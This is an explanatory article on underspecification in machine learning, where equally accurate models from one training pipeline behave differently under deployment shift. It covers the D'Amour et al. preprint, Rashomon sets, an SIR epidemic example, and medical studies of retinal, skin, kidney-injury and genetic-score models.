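# Underspecification in machine learning: equally accurate models that behave differently in use

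## What held-out accuracy settles and what it leaves open

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier twice with the same code and photographs. The two resulting models may be equally accurate on test photographs, but one may be far less accurate than the other on blurred pictures. The test scores give the engineer no reason to prefer either model, so the choice of which to deploy is arbitrary.

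The term has had this meaning since November 2020, when Alexander D'Amour and Katherine Heller, research scientists at Google, posted a preprint with 38 co-authors, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), has the same title. Both versions report the effect in medical models, image classifiers and language models, and describe it as one of the key reasons why models that passed their tests fail in practice.

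### From data to a trained model

A supervised model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, such as the word "bird". Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions match the labels on a set of examples. D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" for the full procedure that trains and validates a model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual steps. The engineer splits the data at random into a training part and a validation part, then chooses a family of models, typically by fixing the architecture of a neural network. An optimisation routine searches that family for weights with a low average error on the training part. The engineer then checks the error on the validation part, revises the architecture or the settings, and tries again. Many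 current pipelines train in two stages, first on large general data (pretraining) and then on the task at hand (fine-tuning), but validation works the same way.

Held-out data, also called validation data, helps detect memorisation. A model with enough weights can store the answer to every training example and still fail on new ones, in which case its held-out accuracy will be low. Because the split is random, held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. Held-out accuracy is therefore a fair estimate of accuracy on further examples from that source, unless the engineer has checked the same held-out data so often that the model choices have been fitted to it.

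Training also involves chance. The weights start as random numbers and the examples arrive in shuffled order, and a single number, the random seed, determines both. Each execution of training, called a run, produces one model, whose saved weights are called a checkpoint. A second run with the same instructions but a new seed ends with different weights. The choice of seed is arbitrary, since nobody has a reason to think one seed suits a task better than another. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) identify hardware as another arbitrary influence.

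After validation, a model is often used on inputs unlike those in the held-out data, as when a clinic buys a new camera or a speech recogniser is used with an unfamiliar accent. Such a difference is called a deployment shift. Teney and colleagues illustrate the trouble it causes with photographs of birds, which mostly show natural surroundings, and of cars, which mostly show cities. A model can label nearly all of them correctly from either the object's shape or the background. Held-out photographs have the same pattern, so both rules earn the same score, and they give different answers only on images such as a bird on a city street. The data do not specify that the model should use shape. For other tasks it would even be wrong to prioritise shape, since colour or texture may matter more for recognising traffic signs or outlining structures in medical images. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification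 as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces.

### Predictive risk and the near-optimal set

Let P be the source of the training and held-out examples, treated as a probability distribution over pairs of an input X and its correct label Y. Let F be the family of models under consideration and ℓ a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction according to how wrong it is. The predictive risk of a model f is its average loss over P:

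risk(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) ~ P

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The exact risk can't be computed because P is unknown, so the average loss on held-out data serves as an estimate.

The 2020 preprint writes F∗ for the near-optimal set, meaning all the models a pipeline could return whose risk is about equally low. It leaves "about" informal. A sharper version follows *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), which starts from a reference model f₀ of satisfactory accuracy and a tolerance ε:

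F∗ = { f in F : risk(f) ≤ risk(f₀) + ε }

In practice, the error rate on a test set estimates the risk. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different models in F∗, all with similar risk. This is a problem when those models behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, because the pipeline ranks models by risk and so cannot distinguish them.

Membership in F∗ limits how often models can disagree, as well as their average error. When two models disagree about a case on a yes-or-no task, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that each err on 2% of cases can therefore disagree on at most 4% of further cases from P. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves that a model whose error rate is within ε of the best model's disagrees with the best model on a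 share of cases no greater than twice the best model's error rate, plus ε.

Held-out accuracy gives a much weaker guarantee for any particular part of the data. If a model errs on 2% of all cases and a group of patients makes up 5% of those cases, the model's error rate for that group could be anything from zero to 40%. Held-out accuracy guarantees nothing about inputs that the test distribution P never produces, so two models with 98% held-out accuracy could disagree on all of them.

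Teney and colleagues base a measure on this extreme. They consider the largest set of models within a family that all have low training and validation risk, and in which any two models give different predictions on almost every shifted input. Their "degree of underspecification" is the fraction of the family, by volume, that this set occupies. Read literally, the requirement that any two models disagree is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks they consider, since at least two of any three models must give the same answer to a given input. The definition works better as a description of what to look for, and in their experiments they use a weaker condition, that the models rely on different features of the input.

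### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The 2020 preprint introduces the problem with a model that has just two adjustable numbers. The SIR model, a standard description of an epidemic, divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. With s, i and r as their shares of the population, it reads:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D

dr/dt = i/D

Here β is the transmission rate, the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i. The number of infectious people then grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts depend on β and D only through that difference. Clum and Mixon (2020) make the same observation in *Parameter estimation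 in the SIR model from early infections* and add that the later course of the epidemic depends on the product R = βD, the basic reproduction number, which the difference alone does not determine.

One disease has a transmission rate of β = 0.3 per day and an infectious period of D = 10 days, and another has β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. Cases of both grow at 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days, but the diseases' reproduction numbers are 3 and 1.4.

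The size of the peak follows from the equations. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs), and integrating from a start with nearly everyone susceptible gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R. The infectious share stops rising when βs = 1/D, which happens when s has fallen to 1/R. Substituting that value gives a peak share of 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, which is about 30% of the population for the first disease and about 4.5% for the second.

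| | Long infectious period | Short infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Infectious period D | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate β − 1/D, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number R = βD | 3 | 1.4 |
| Peak share infectious at once | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 94% | 51% |
| Early growth rate if β halves, per day | +0.05 | −0.15 |

The last row matters most to a health ministry. If people halve their contacts in the first weeks, the second epidemic dies out, while the first keeps growing, but more slowly. Someone who fitted the model to early counts and checked it against a random held-out sample of early days would find the two pairs of numbers equally good, but the two pairs would lead to opposite advice. In the preprint's version, which pair the fitting routine returns depends on its starting values.

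Later case counts would help tell the two diseases apart, but more counts from the same weeks would not, because both diseases produce the same counts in that period. Once a tenth of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.17 and 0.13 per day, although real counts are noisy enough to hide a gap of that size for a while. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, explain theoretically why inference from noisy data well before the peak is so unreliable. The other remedy is to collect a different kind of data. Anyone who follows individual patients can measure D directly and then calculate β from the growth rate. Clum and Mixon cite early work on Covid-19 in Wuhan that also went beyond case counts, by tracing contacts to identify who had exposed whom.

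Epidemiologists knew about this problem before machine learning had a name for it. An appendix to *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) plots SIR models with reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 that fit the same early growth equally well and then diverge. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) finds that early in an outbreak the plausible parameter values cluster along a surface of constant growth rate. It concludes that the model is better at forecasting the timing and height of the peak than at recovering the mechanism, which makes forecasts of the effects of intervening on transmission or recovery the least reliable. Unlike the SIR model, which has two parameters, a neural network has millions of weights and no equations that show which combinations of them the data leave undetermined.

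### Failures that every accurate model shares

Some near-optimal fits to the early epidemic forecast the peak correctly and others do not. Researchers had long studied a different kind of failure, which the 2020 preprint calls structural. In a structural failure, the training data favour the wrong behaviour. A model has to behave wrongly to be accurate on P, so every accurate model fails in the same way.

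The preprint gives the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet pen before removing it, and the marks then appear in the photograph. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a neural network for recognising melanoma that was approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. The network correctly classified 90 of the 107 moles (84.1%) as benign without ink, but only 49 (45.8%) with ink beside them. It identified all 23 melanomas in the marked pictures and 22 in the unmarked ones, as one would expect if ink raises every lesion's melanoma score. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the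 network classified 97.2% of the moles as benign.

The study suggests that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. If so, ink gave information about the diagnosis that the lesion itself did not, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images from the same collection, which makes the failure structural. If the lesion alone had determined every diagnosis, the ink would have been redundant, like the greenery behind the birds, and the near-optimal set would have included both models that used it and models that did not. The same cue can therefore lead to either kind of failure, depending on whether near-optimal accuracy on P requires it.

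An engineer can't tell which kind of failure has occurred by looking at one trained model, but can by training several. If the engineer retrains the classifier with ten seeds and all ten copies raise false alarms on images with ink, the data are probably the cause. If the copies score similarly on held-out images but ink doesn't affect three of them, then a model can reach that accuracy without making the mistake, and the pipeline is underspecified. The ink study tested only one network, so the case for calling its failure structural rests on the suggested make-up of the training images, not on retraining.

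One well-behaved copy shows that accuracy and good behaviour are compatible. Ten badly behaved copies are weaker evidence that they are incompatible, because all ten share an architecture and an optimisation routine, which may lead every run to the same part of the near-optimal set. Teney and colleagues remark that different starting weights do not always produce models that differ much. A failure that looks structural because it persists across seeds could therefore disappear under a different architecture, which would suggest that it came from underspecification.

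The distinction between structural failure and underspecification matters in practice because the two need different repairs. To fix a structural failure, an engineer must change the data or the objective, and will usually lose some held-out accuracy because the unwanted behavior was contributing to it. An underspecified pipeline could already produce a better model with the same held-out accuracy, but it has no criterion for selecting that model.

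### Stress tests

A stress test supplies such a criterion by probing one required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not check. The 2020 preprint distinguishes three designs for these tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer prediction, still uses the same three.

A stratified test breaks down the held-out score by subgroup, for example by patients' skin type, without introducing any deployment shift. It finds errors that an average can hide, such as a 40% error rate in a small group when the overall rate is 2%. Its weakness is that some subgroups have few examples. For a model that is 90% accurate, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 examples and 3 points on 100, so scores for small subgroups vary widely by chance.

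In a shifted test, the engineer measures accuracy again on data from a different distribution than the held-out data. The new data may be real, such as images from a camera not represented in the training set, or artificial, such as the old test images after blurring or pixelation. Artificial shifts are easy to produce, and the altered images keep their original labels. But the test does not show how well these shifts represent the ones a model will encounter in use.

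A contrastive test compares a model's predictions on matched pairs of inputs. The engineer changes one feature that should make no difference, such as the gender of a pronoun in a sentence or the time of day in a medical record, and checks whether the prediction changes. The engineer often does not need the correct label, because the test only checks whether the two predictions match. This design comes closest to showing what a model responds to, but it also depends most on the judgement of whoever writes the edits. That person must be right that the feature is irrelevant and must change nothing else.

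All three depend on someone having thought of the requirement. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) instead starts with two candidate models that agree on all the observed data, and formalises the smallest stress test that would decide between them. In the epidemic example, halving contacts for a week would be enough to decide between them. A method by Hinns and colleagues, described in the prostate cancer study, doesn't need a required behaviour. It compares the explanations that feature-attribution software generates for models from the same pipeline, and treats disagreement among the explanations as a sign of underspecification.

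### Retraining as a test of the pipeline

A single model's score on a stress test describes only that model, so learning about the pipeline requires repeating the training. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes how this was done for the 2020 preprint. For each application, the researchers first devised a stress test for some behaviour of practical importance. They then trained several versions of the model on the same data by the same procedure, usually changing only the random starting weights, and confirmed that all the versions had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test set. Finally, they ran the stress test on each version. Scores varied substantially more on the stress test than on the ordinary test, sometimes by an order of magnitude.

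The argument depends on the versions having equal held-out accuracy. If they had differed, ordinary validation could have picked the best one, and a spread in stress-test results would show little more than that some training runs had gone badly.

The preprint interprets the spread by looking at three properties. The first is the size of the variation across runs, which should be large compared with the variation in held-out accuracy and larger than chance would produce on a stress test of that size. The second is predictability. If the versions with slightly better held-out accuracy were reliably better under stress, an engineer could go on choosing by validation score, so the damaging finding is a weak relation between the two. The third is whether the differences are systematic, meaning that a version that does badly does so consistently, for instance across related tests, rather than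 just missing a few unlucky examples. A systematic difference indicates that the runs process the input in different ways.

The second property is the most open to argument. Among models chosen for nearly equal held-out accuracy, there is little variation in accuracy to correlate with anything, so a weak relation within such a group is compatible with a strong one across pipelines whose accuracies range widely. Teney and colleagues acknowledge published work that recommends in-distribution validation as a guide to performance under shift. They reply that this link cannot be relied on without further assumptions, because it does not follow from the definition of risk. These claims can both be true, since better pipelines may on the whole be more robust even if the choice among one pipeline's runs is still a matter of chance.

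Changing the seed is also about the smallest intervention possible, so the spread it produces is better read as a lower limit. D'Amour reports the team's conjecture that many successful applications have far larger sets of equally good models behind them, because modern pipelines have so many settings. Variation from seeds alone is enough to make routine comparisons between methods less reliable. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of the medical-imaging classification papers they examined, and 53% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image), had more than a 5% probability that their claim to outperform a rival method was false. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that this calculation ignores the seed. Two runs of one method can differ by a statistically significant margin, so comparing one run of each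 of two methods cannot distinguish a seed effect from a real advantage. Once variance from the seed is included, a claim of superiority needs more evidence.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had met the same phenomenon two decades earlier. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables, which allows about 140,000 subsets. He showed three equations with errors within 1% of each other and almost no variables in common. He also described running a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour writes that he noticed only after finishing the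 2020 study that Breiman's paper already contained a small version of it.

Breiman was worried about explanation. If three equations predict equally well but differ in which variables are important, a scientist should not trust any of them as an account of how nature works. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates this as a difficulty for anyone who hopes to determine which model generated the data. The work on underspecification shows that people who only want predictions avoid the difficulty only while the inputs keep coming from P, where all three equations predict equally well. The near-optimal set of models is now usually called the "Rashomon set".

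Marx and colleagues found that models of nearly equal accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same individuals even when the data distribution does not shift. They call this predictive multiplicity and measure it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced the chosen one, and ambiguity is the share of individuals whose prediction changes under at least one competing model.

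Their smallest example places 25 points at each corner of a square and gives diagonally opposite corners the same label. No straight line separates the two classes. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, 75%, and each gets a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree on half the points, and the predicted label of every point depends on which of the four is chosen.

The measures are also high on real records. Marx and colleagues used the COMPAS dataset on criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had published to study predictions of reoffending. They computed the most accurate linear classifier exactly, so a poor fit could not explain the result. A competitor 1% less accurate gave conflicting predictions for more than 17% of the people, and the choice of model affected the prediction for 44%. By the bound on disagreement, a discrepancy of 17% at a tolerance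 of 1% is possible only if the best classifier is wrong about at least 8% of the people. Predictive multiplicity shrinks as accuracy rises, but disagreement on shifted inputs may not, so a model with excellent held-out accuracy can still come from a badly underspecified pipeline.

Researchers use the terms for this problem differently. Teney and colleagues call the Rashomon effect "almost synonymous" with underspecification, but reserve "underspecification" for differences that appear under shift. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) favours one broad definition, under which two models exhibit multiplicity whenever they match on some chosen measures of performance and differ on another, such as robustness to shifted data. A practical reason to prefer the narrower usage is that an auditor can count conflicting predictions using the data already in hand, but needs inputs that the original data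 do not contain to find out how equally accurate models diverge under a shift.

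## Medical models: retinal photographs, skin photographs, kidney records and genetic scores

Four of the experiments that D'Amour and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022 concern medicine. The 2020 preprint describes models that work from retinal photographs, skin photographs, hospital records and DNA. Developers often train a medical model on data from a few hospitals and then supply it to others with different equipment, staff and patients. Medical researchers call a test at a site that contributed no training data "external validation", and D'Amour and Heller point out that it has historically been part of the reporting guidelines STARD and TRIPOD. An external validation usually tests one model, but D'Amour and colleagues wanted to know whether a model from a second run of the same pipeline would have got the same result.

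### A camera absent from training

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and can cause swelling at the centre of the retina. Both threaten sight and are visible in a photograph of the retina. The researchers took a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on retinal photographs from the United States and India. They repeated the fine-tuning ten times, changing only the random seed. D'Amour and Heller describe the pipeline as a research precursor to a medical application.

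Clinics use many makes of camera, and a screening model is most useful in places that have few specialists and whatever equipment they can get. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The researchers stress-tested the models on photographs from a fifth type and measured each model's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten models had nearly the same AUC on the ordinary test set, but their AUCs varied more on the new camera type.

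The ordinary test set had 3,712 images and the new camera's had only 287. Scores vary more by chance on a small test set, so the wider spread on the new camera's images is weak evidence by itself. The preprint reports p = 0.007 for the wider spread, meaning that if the models were really as uniform on the new camera as on the old ones, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a benchmark study, an outside dataset of similar size (322 images) left each model's AUC uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. That figure overstates the noise in the retinal comparison, because all ten models assessed the same 287 photographs. An unusually hard set would lower all ten scores together, and only photographs that the models rank differently can make their scores differ.

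The size of the effect is harder to judge than its existence, because the researchers plotted each model's distance from the group average in multiples of the standard deviation on the ordinary test. These units make a change in spread easy to see but don't show how large it is in AUC. If ten models score almost identically on the ordinary test, a spread several times wider may still be too small to matter in a clinic.

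Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras, but their curves differed on the fifth. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the eyes to which it gives a 30% risk are diseased. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed risk would therefore send different numbers of people to a specialist depending on the seed, and this could happen even if both models ranked the patients in the same order. The comparison covers only one of 45 possible pairs of models, so it shows that such a divergence can occur but not how often it does.

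### Accuracy by skin type

The skin experiment used a similar design on a pipeline that recognises common skin conditions from photographs. The researchers again fine-tuned ten models that differed only in their seed. They tested these models on the ordinary test photographs, rather than on images from a new camera or clinic, and calculated each model's accuracy separately for each skin type. The types come from a scale that dermatologists use, which runs from I (the palest skin) to VI (the darkest).

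Overall accuracy was stable across the ten models. Accuracy within a skin type varied more, and a model that did relatively well on one type did not necessarily do well on another. Some models would therefore look fairer than others, although the same pipeline produced them all. An auditor who found no gap between skin types in one model would need to test again if the developer retrained it, even with the same code and photographs.

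The statistical support is weak. Smaller groups produce noisier scores, and only for type IV did the models vary more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.03). The preprint rightly calls the analysis exploratory. If the researchers had tested all six types on the scale and the models did not really differ on any of them, there would still be about a 17% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. With four types, the chance would be about 11%.

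The skin types are also uncertain. D'Amour and Heller explain that laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from old photographs, so some are probably wrong. Such errors usually mix the groups, which brings the measured accuracy within each group closer to the overall accuracy, so they are more likely to have hidden a difference between the models than to have created one. That is a reason to repeat the test with better labels and more patients, but one borderline p-value still doesn't establish a difference, and the evidence is considerably weaker than for the retinal result.

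### Kidney injury and the routine of the ward

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, common among hospital patients. Doctors diagnose it largely from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. With a day or two of warning, they could change a patient's drugs or fluids. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind built a model to give such a warning. D'Amour and colleagues retrained it on de-identified records of more than 700,000 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The records group each patient's measurements, drugs and diagnoses into six-hour blocks, and at each block the model estimates the risk of kidney injury within the next 48 hours.

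The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a record one block at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier blocks. The researchers used three designs for the unit that maintains this summary and trained each with five seeds, for 15 networks in total. The networks differ in design as well as seed, a slightly broader variation than in the imaging experiments.

They scored the networks by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases for which it raises an alarm. A model can increase its recall by raising more alarms, but this usually lowers its precision. The area under the curve summarises this trade-off over all alarm thresholds. The researchers normalised the score to allow for how rare kidney injury is. On the ordinary test data, the 15 networks scored between 34.59 and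 36.61, a range the preprint describes as tight.

A hospital record contains information about both the patient's body and how the hospital works. For example, it may include the creatinine level in a blood sample and the hour at which a nurse drew the sample, which mostly reflects the hospital's routine. Most patients have blood taken in the morning, when the laboratory routinely runs a broad panel of tests. If staff are worried about a patient, they may take an extra sample at another hour, and the doctor will often order only a short panel. A network can therefore learn to associate a short panel at an unusual hour with high risk, regardless of the test results. This rule works well as long as the ward keeps to its routine. If the hospital moves its blood round to the evening, or the model is used at another hospital with different habits, the same rule could raise or lower a patient's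 predicted risk for no medical reason.

To find out how far the networks depended on such cues, the researchers altered the test records in two ways:

- They moved all of a patient's data to a different time of day by a fixed offset. The measurements, their order and the gaps between them stayed the same.
- They made the same move and also deleted every blood test that was not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury, which removed most of the difference between a broad routine panel and a short urgent one.

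A network that responded only to physiology should give about the same risk before and after the shift in time, since changing the recorded time from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. doesn't change the health of a patient's kidneys. The preprint reports that the scores fell and spread out more, especially when the two changes were combined.

The second alteration, deleting tests that are not needed to diagnose kidney injury, removes medical information along with the traces of ward routine, because those tests can still help to predict the injury. For example, a high white blood cell count may indicate a severe infection, and severe infections often damage the kidneys. A lower score after the deletion therefore does not prove that a network had relied on the routine. The shift in time is a cleaner test, although it too creates records that a network would rarely have seen in training, such as a full routine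 panel late at night.

The reported scores on unaltered records, 34.59 to 36.61, span 2.02 points, but a table in the preprint's appendix gives spreads of 1.14 to 1.22 points on unaltered records and of 1.47 and 1.74 points on altered ones. The figure of 34.59 may be a misprint. If it is correct, the networks differed more on unaltered records than on altered ones, and the overall scores are not evidence of underspecification. If the appendix is correct, the spread grew modestly on altered records, by roughly 20% to 50%.

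Individual decisions give better evidence. The researchers took two networks with the same design but different seeds and compared them at times when patients had a creatinine measurement. Altering the records changed both networks' risk estimates, but one network was far more sensitive than the other. The researchers then counted how often a change moved a patient's estimated risk across the network's alarm threshold, in either direction. The two networks reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients at different times. An average score can hide this completely, because if each network misses a hundred cases it would otherwise have caught, both scores fall by a similar amount even if the two groups of patients barely overlap.

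In an ablation, the researchers removed the time stamp from the inputs, a change any hospital engineer could make, and trained the networks again. The new networks were as accurate on the ordinary test data as those trained with the time stamp, so the dependence on the clock was unnecessary. The near-optimal set therefore included networks that never received the time stamp, which means the failure was not structural, but nothing in the original pipeline favoured those networks.

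Without the time stamp, however, a network can still infer that it is morning when a full panel of laboratory results arrives. Deleting laboratory tests, despite its faults, is therefore a useful addition to shifting the time. Both alterations simulate what could happen if a hospital changed its routine, but D'Amour and colleagues did not test the networks at a hospital that had done so.

### Interchangeable genetic variants

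The genetic experiment involves no neural network and no random seed, and the source of the trouble is in plain view. A polygenic score predicts a trait from many small differences in DNA, called variants. It is a weighted sum:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ

Here gⱼ is the number of copies of variant j a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and wⱼ is the model's weight for that variant. The trait in this experiment was pressure inside the eye, a risk factor for glaucoma. The data came from UK Biobank, a research collection of genetic and medical records from about half a million volunteers.

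People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to occur together. Within one population, a variant that affects eye pressure may be almost perfectly correlated with several neighbours that have no effect, which makes it hard to tell from the data which one matters. Geneticists usually group closely correlated variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. PLINK, a widely used program, chooses the representative by a standard rule. Nearly any variant in the cluster would work for predicting the trait in the same population.

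The choice matters when the correlations change. If a variant accounts for a share h of the variation in eye pressure, and a neighbour with no effect of its own has a correlation of r with it, a score based on the neighbour accounts for a share r²h. With an r of 0.98 in the population that supplied the training data, the neighbour accounts for 96% as much of the variation as the real cause, and no ordinary test would tell them apart. In a population with a different ancestral history, r might be 0.6, and the neighbour would account for only 36% as much. These correlations are invented, but D'Amour and colleagues exploited the same mechanism.

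They built 1,000 linear models, each with its own selection of representatives from the same clusters, and included one that followed PLINK's rule. They fitted the models on a mainly British group of volunteers, then tested them on other people from that group and on a second group that the preprint labels "non-British". The models performed about equally well on the British test data but varied much more on the second group. Performance on the two groups was only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135. A model's rank on the British data therefore accounts for roughly 2% (0.135 squared) of the variation in its rank on the second group.

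A low correlation is partly to be expected among models that perform almost equally well, but anyone choosing among these models with British data alone would face the same problem. A more serious limitation is that "non-British" combines people of many ancestries and backgrounds, and a model that transfers well to one group may transfer badly to another. The ensemble is also broader than normal practice would produce, because geneticists choose representatives with a rule like PLINK's rather than at random. The experiment therefore shows how far the data leave the choice of model open, but it is weaker evidence of how much published scores vary.

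Of the four medical cases, this one has the clearest explanation, because the models are simple enough that we can see exactly which choice the data did not determine and why it was harmless in one population but not in another.

### Retraining studies from 2026

A proper replication needs several runs of one pipeline, similar results on familiar data, and a test on data from somewhere else. Few studies meet all three conditions. The review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* found that only 12 of 69 studies had validated their models on data from other institutions. It also found that 58% reported using fixed random seeds, and it recommended that all studies use them. Fixing the seed lets another laboratory reproduce one particular model, but it does not show how models from other seeds would behave. Even researchers who compare seeds may not do so on outside data. *Data-Quality-Aware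 Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) trained its retinal classifiers with three seeds and found that accuracy on familiar data had a standard deviation of less than 0.01, but it used only the model from seed 42 for its tests on outside data.

The closest successor to the 2020 retinal experiment, *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026), did test all its runs on photographs from an outside source. The researchers trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale, using 2,930 photographs from a public dataset called APTOS. They tested it on 366 other APTOS photographs and then, without any adjustment, on 1,744 photographs from another collection, Messidor-2. They trained and tested the network four times, each with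 a different random seed.

Their main measure was the quadratic weighted kappa, which compares a model's grades with the reference grades and penalises each error by the square of its distance:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/16

Oᵢⱼ is the number of images with reference grade i and predicted grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

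On APTOS, the four models had a mean kappa of 0.882 with a standard deviation of 0.009. On Messidor-2, the mean was 0.410 and the standard deviation was 0.057, about six times as large. Four runs are too few to estimate that ratio precisely. But the design avoids the main weakness of the 2020 test, because the outside test set, Messidor-2, is larger than the APTOS test set, so its scores should vary less from sampling noise.

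The differences would matter to patients. Of the 457 photographs in Messidor-2 that show disease serious enough for referral, the best of the four models detected 160 (35%) and the worst about 73 (16%). The ordinary test would not have helped anyone choose between them, because the model with the highest kappa on Messidor-2, trained with seed 42, had the lowest kappa of the four on APTOS. Training with seed 42 again in a different session gave a kappa of 0.442 on Messidor-2 instead of 0.455, so the seed did not completely determine the result.

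Still, most of the failure in this study has nothing to do with the seed. All four models lost around half of their kappa on Messidor-2, and none was fit for use there. Boumeshed and colleagues looked for causes in the model from seed 42. Its decision thresholds were far too high for the new images, and resetting them using reference grades from Messidor-2 raised kappa from 0.455 to 0.583, recovering about a third of the loss. When they skipped a contrast-enhancing step on the Messidor-2 photographs, kappa fell to 0.326, a larger change than the standard deviation between seeds. The researchers add that the two collections may follow different grading conventions, in which case some of the apparent errors are disagreements between the graders. The pipeline was also small and fairly fragile, and it was trained on a dataset with many duplicate images. A better pipeline might show less variation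 between seeds, or the same variation around a higher average.

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements…*, used several seeds on a much larger scale. They trained networks on hospital records to predict death within 30 days from the first six hours in intensive care. They used 65,366 stays at a Boston hospital, trained each version of the model with five seeds, and tested the models, without retraining, on three outside databases: one from 208 US hospitals, one from Stanford and one from Bern in Switzerland. AUC was 0.897 in Boston, 0.833 in Bern, 0.774 at Stanford and 0.727 across the 208 hospitals. Each AUC comes from the averaged predictions of five runs, so the figures don't measure how much the runs differed.

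Two results in Ismukhamedova and colleagues indicate that the runs produced different models even on the Boston data. A single network had an average AUC of 0.891 there, while averaging the predictions of all five seeds gave 0.897. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Combining five fits of a logistic regression, a linear model that can hardly vary between runs, gave no improvement (0.8843 against 0.8844 for one fit). The choice of when to stop training was also close to arbitrary. In all 75 runs of the main experiment, the second-best stopping point scored within one standard error of the selected one.

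The results from the outside databases have two limitations. Neither the Bern nor the Stanford database records the time of death, so the researchers had to approximate it from the length of the stay. None of the outside databases contained the heart tracings or radiology reports that some versions of the model could use, so the comparison covers only the part of the model that uses routine measurements.

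In other studies, the seed's importance depends on the task. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours on scans from African hospitals, one of which first uses a detector to locate the tumour. For the tumour's core, changing only the detector's seed made as much difference as changing the system. For the whole tumour, the seed mattered much less than the choice of system. A researcher who trained each system only once could therefore have drawn a sound conclusion about whole tumours, but any difference on cores might have come from the seed.

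Variation between seeds also depends on the pretrained network. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained networks on chest X-rays, then repeated the process with three new seeds. The standard deviation of AUC across seeds was 0.001 or less for two of the networks, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's three new runs had an average AUC of 0.579, compared with 0.616 for the original run. The procedure was the same for all four networks, so the difference must come from the pretrained networks or from how they respond to this kind of fine-tuning.

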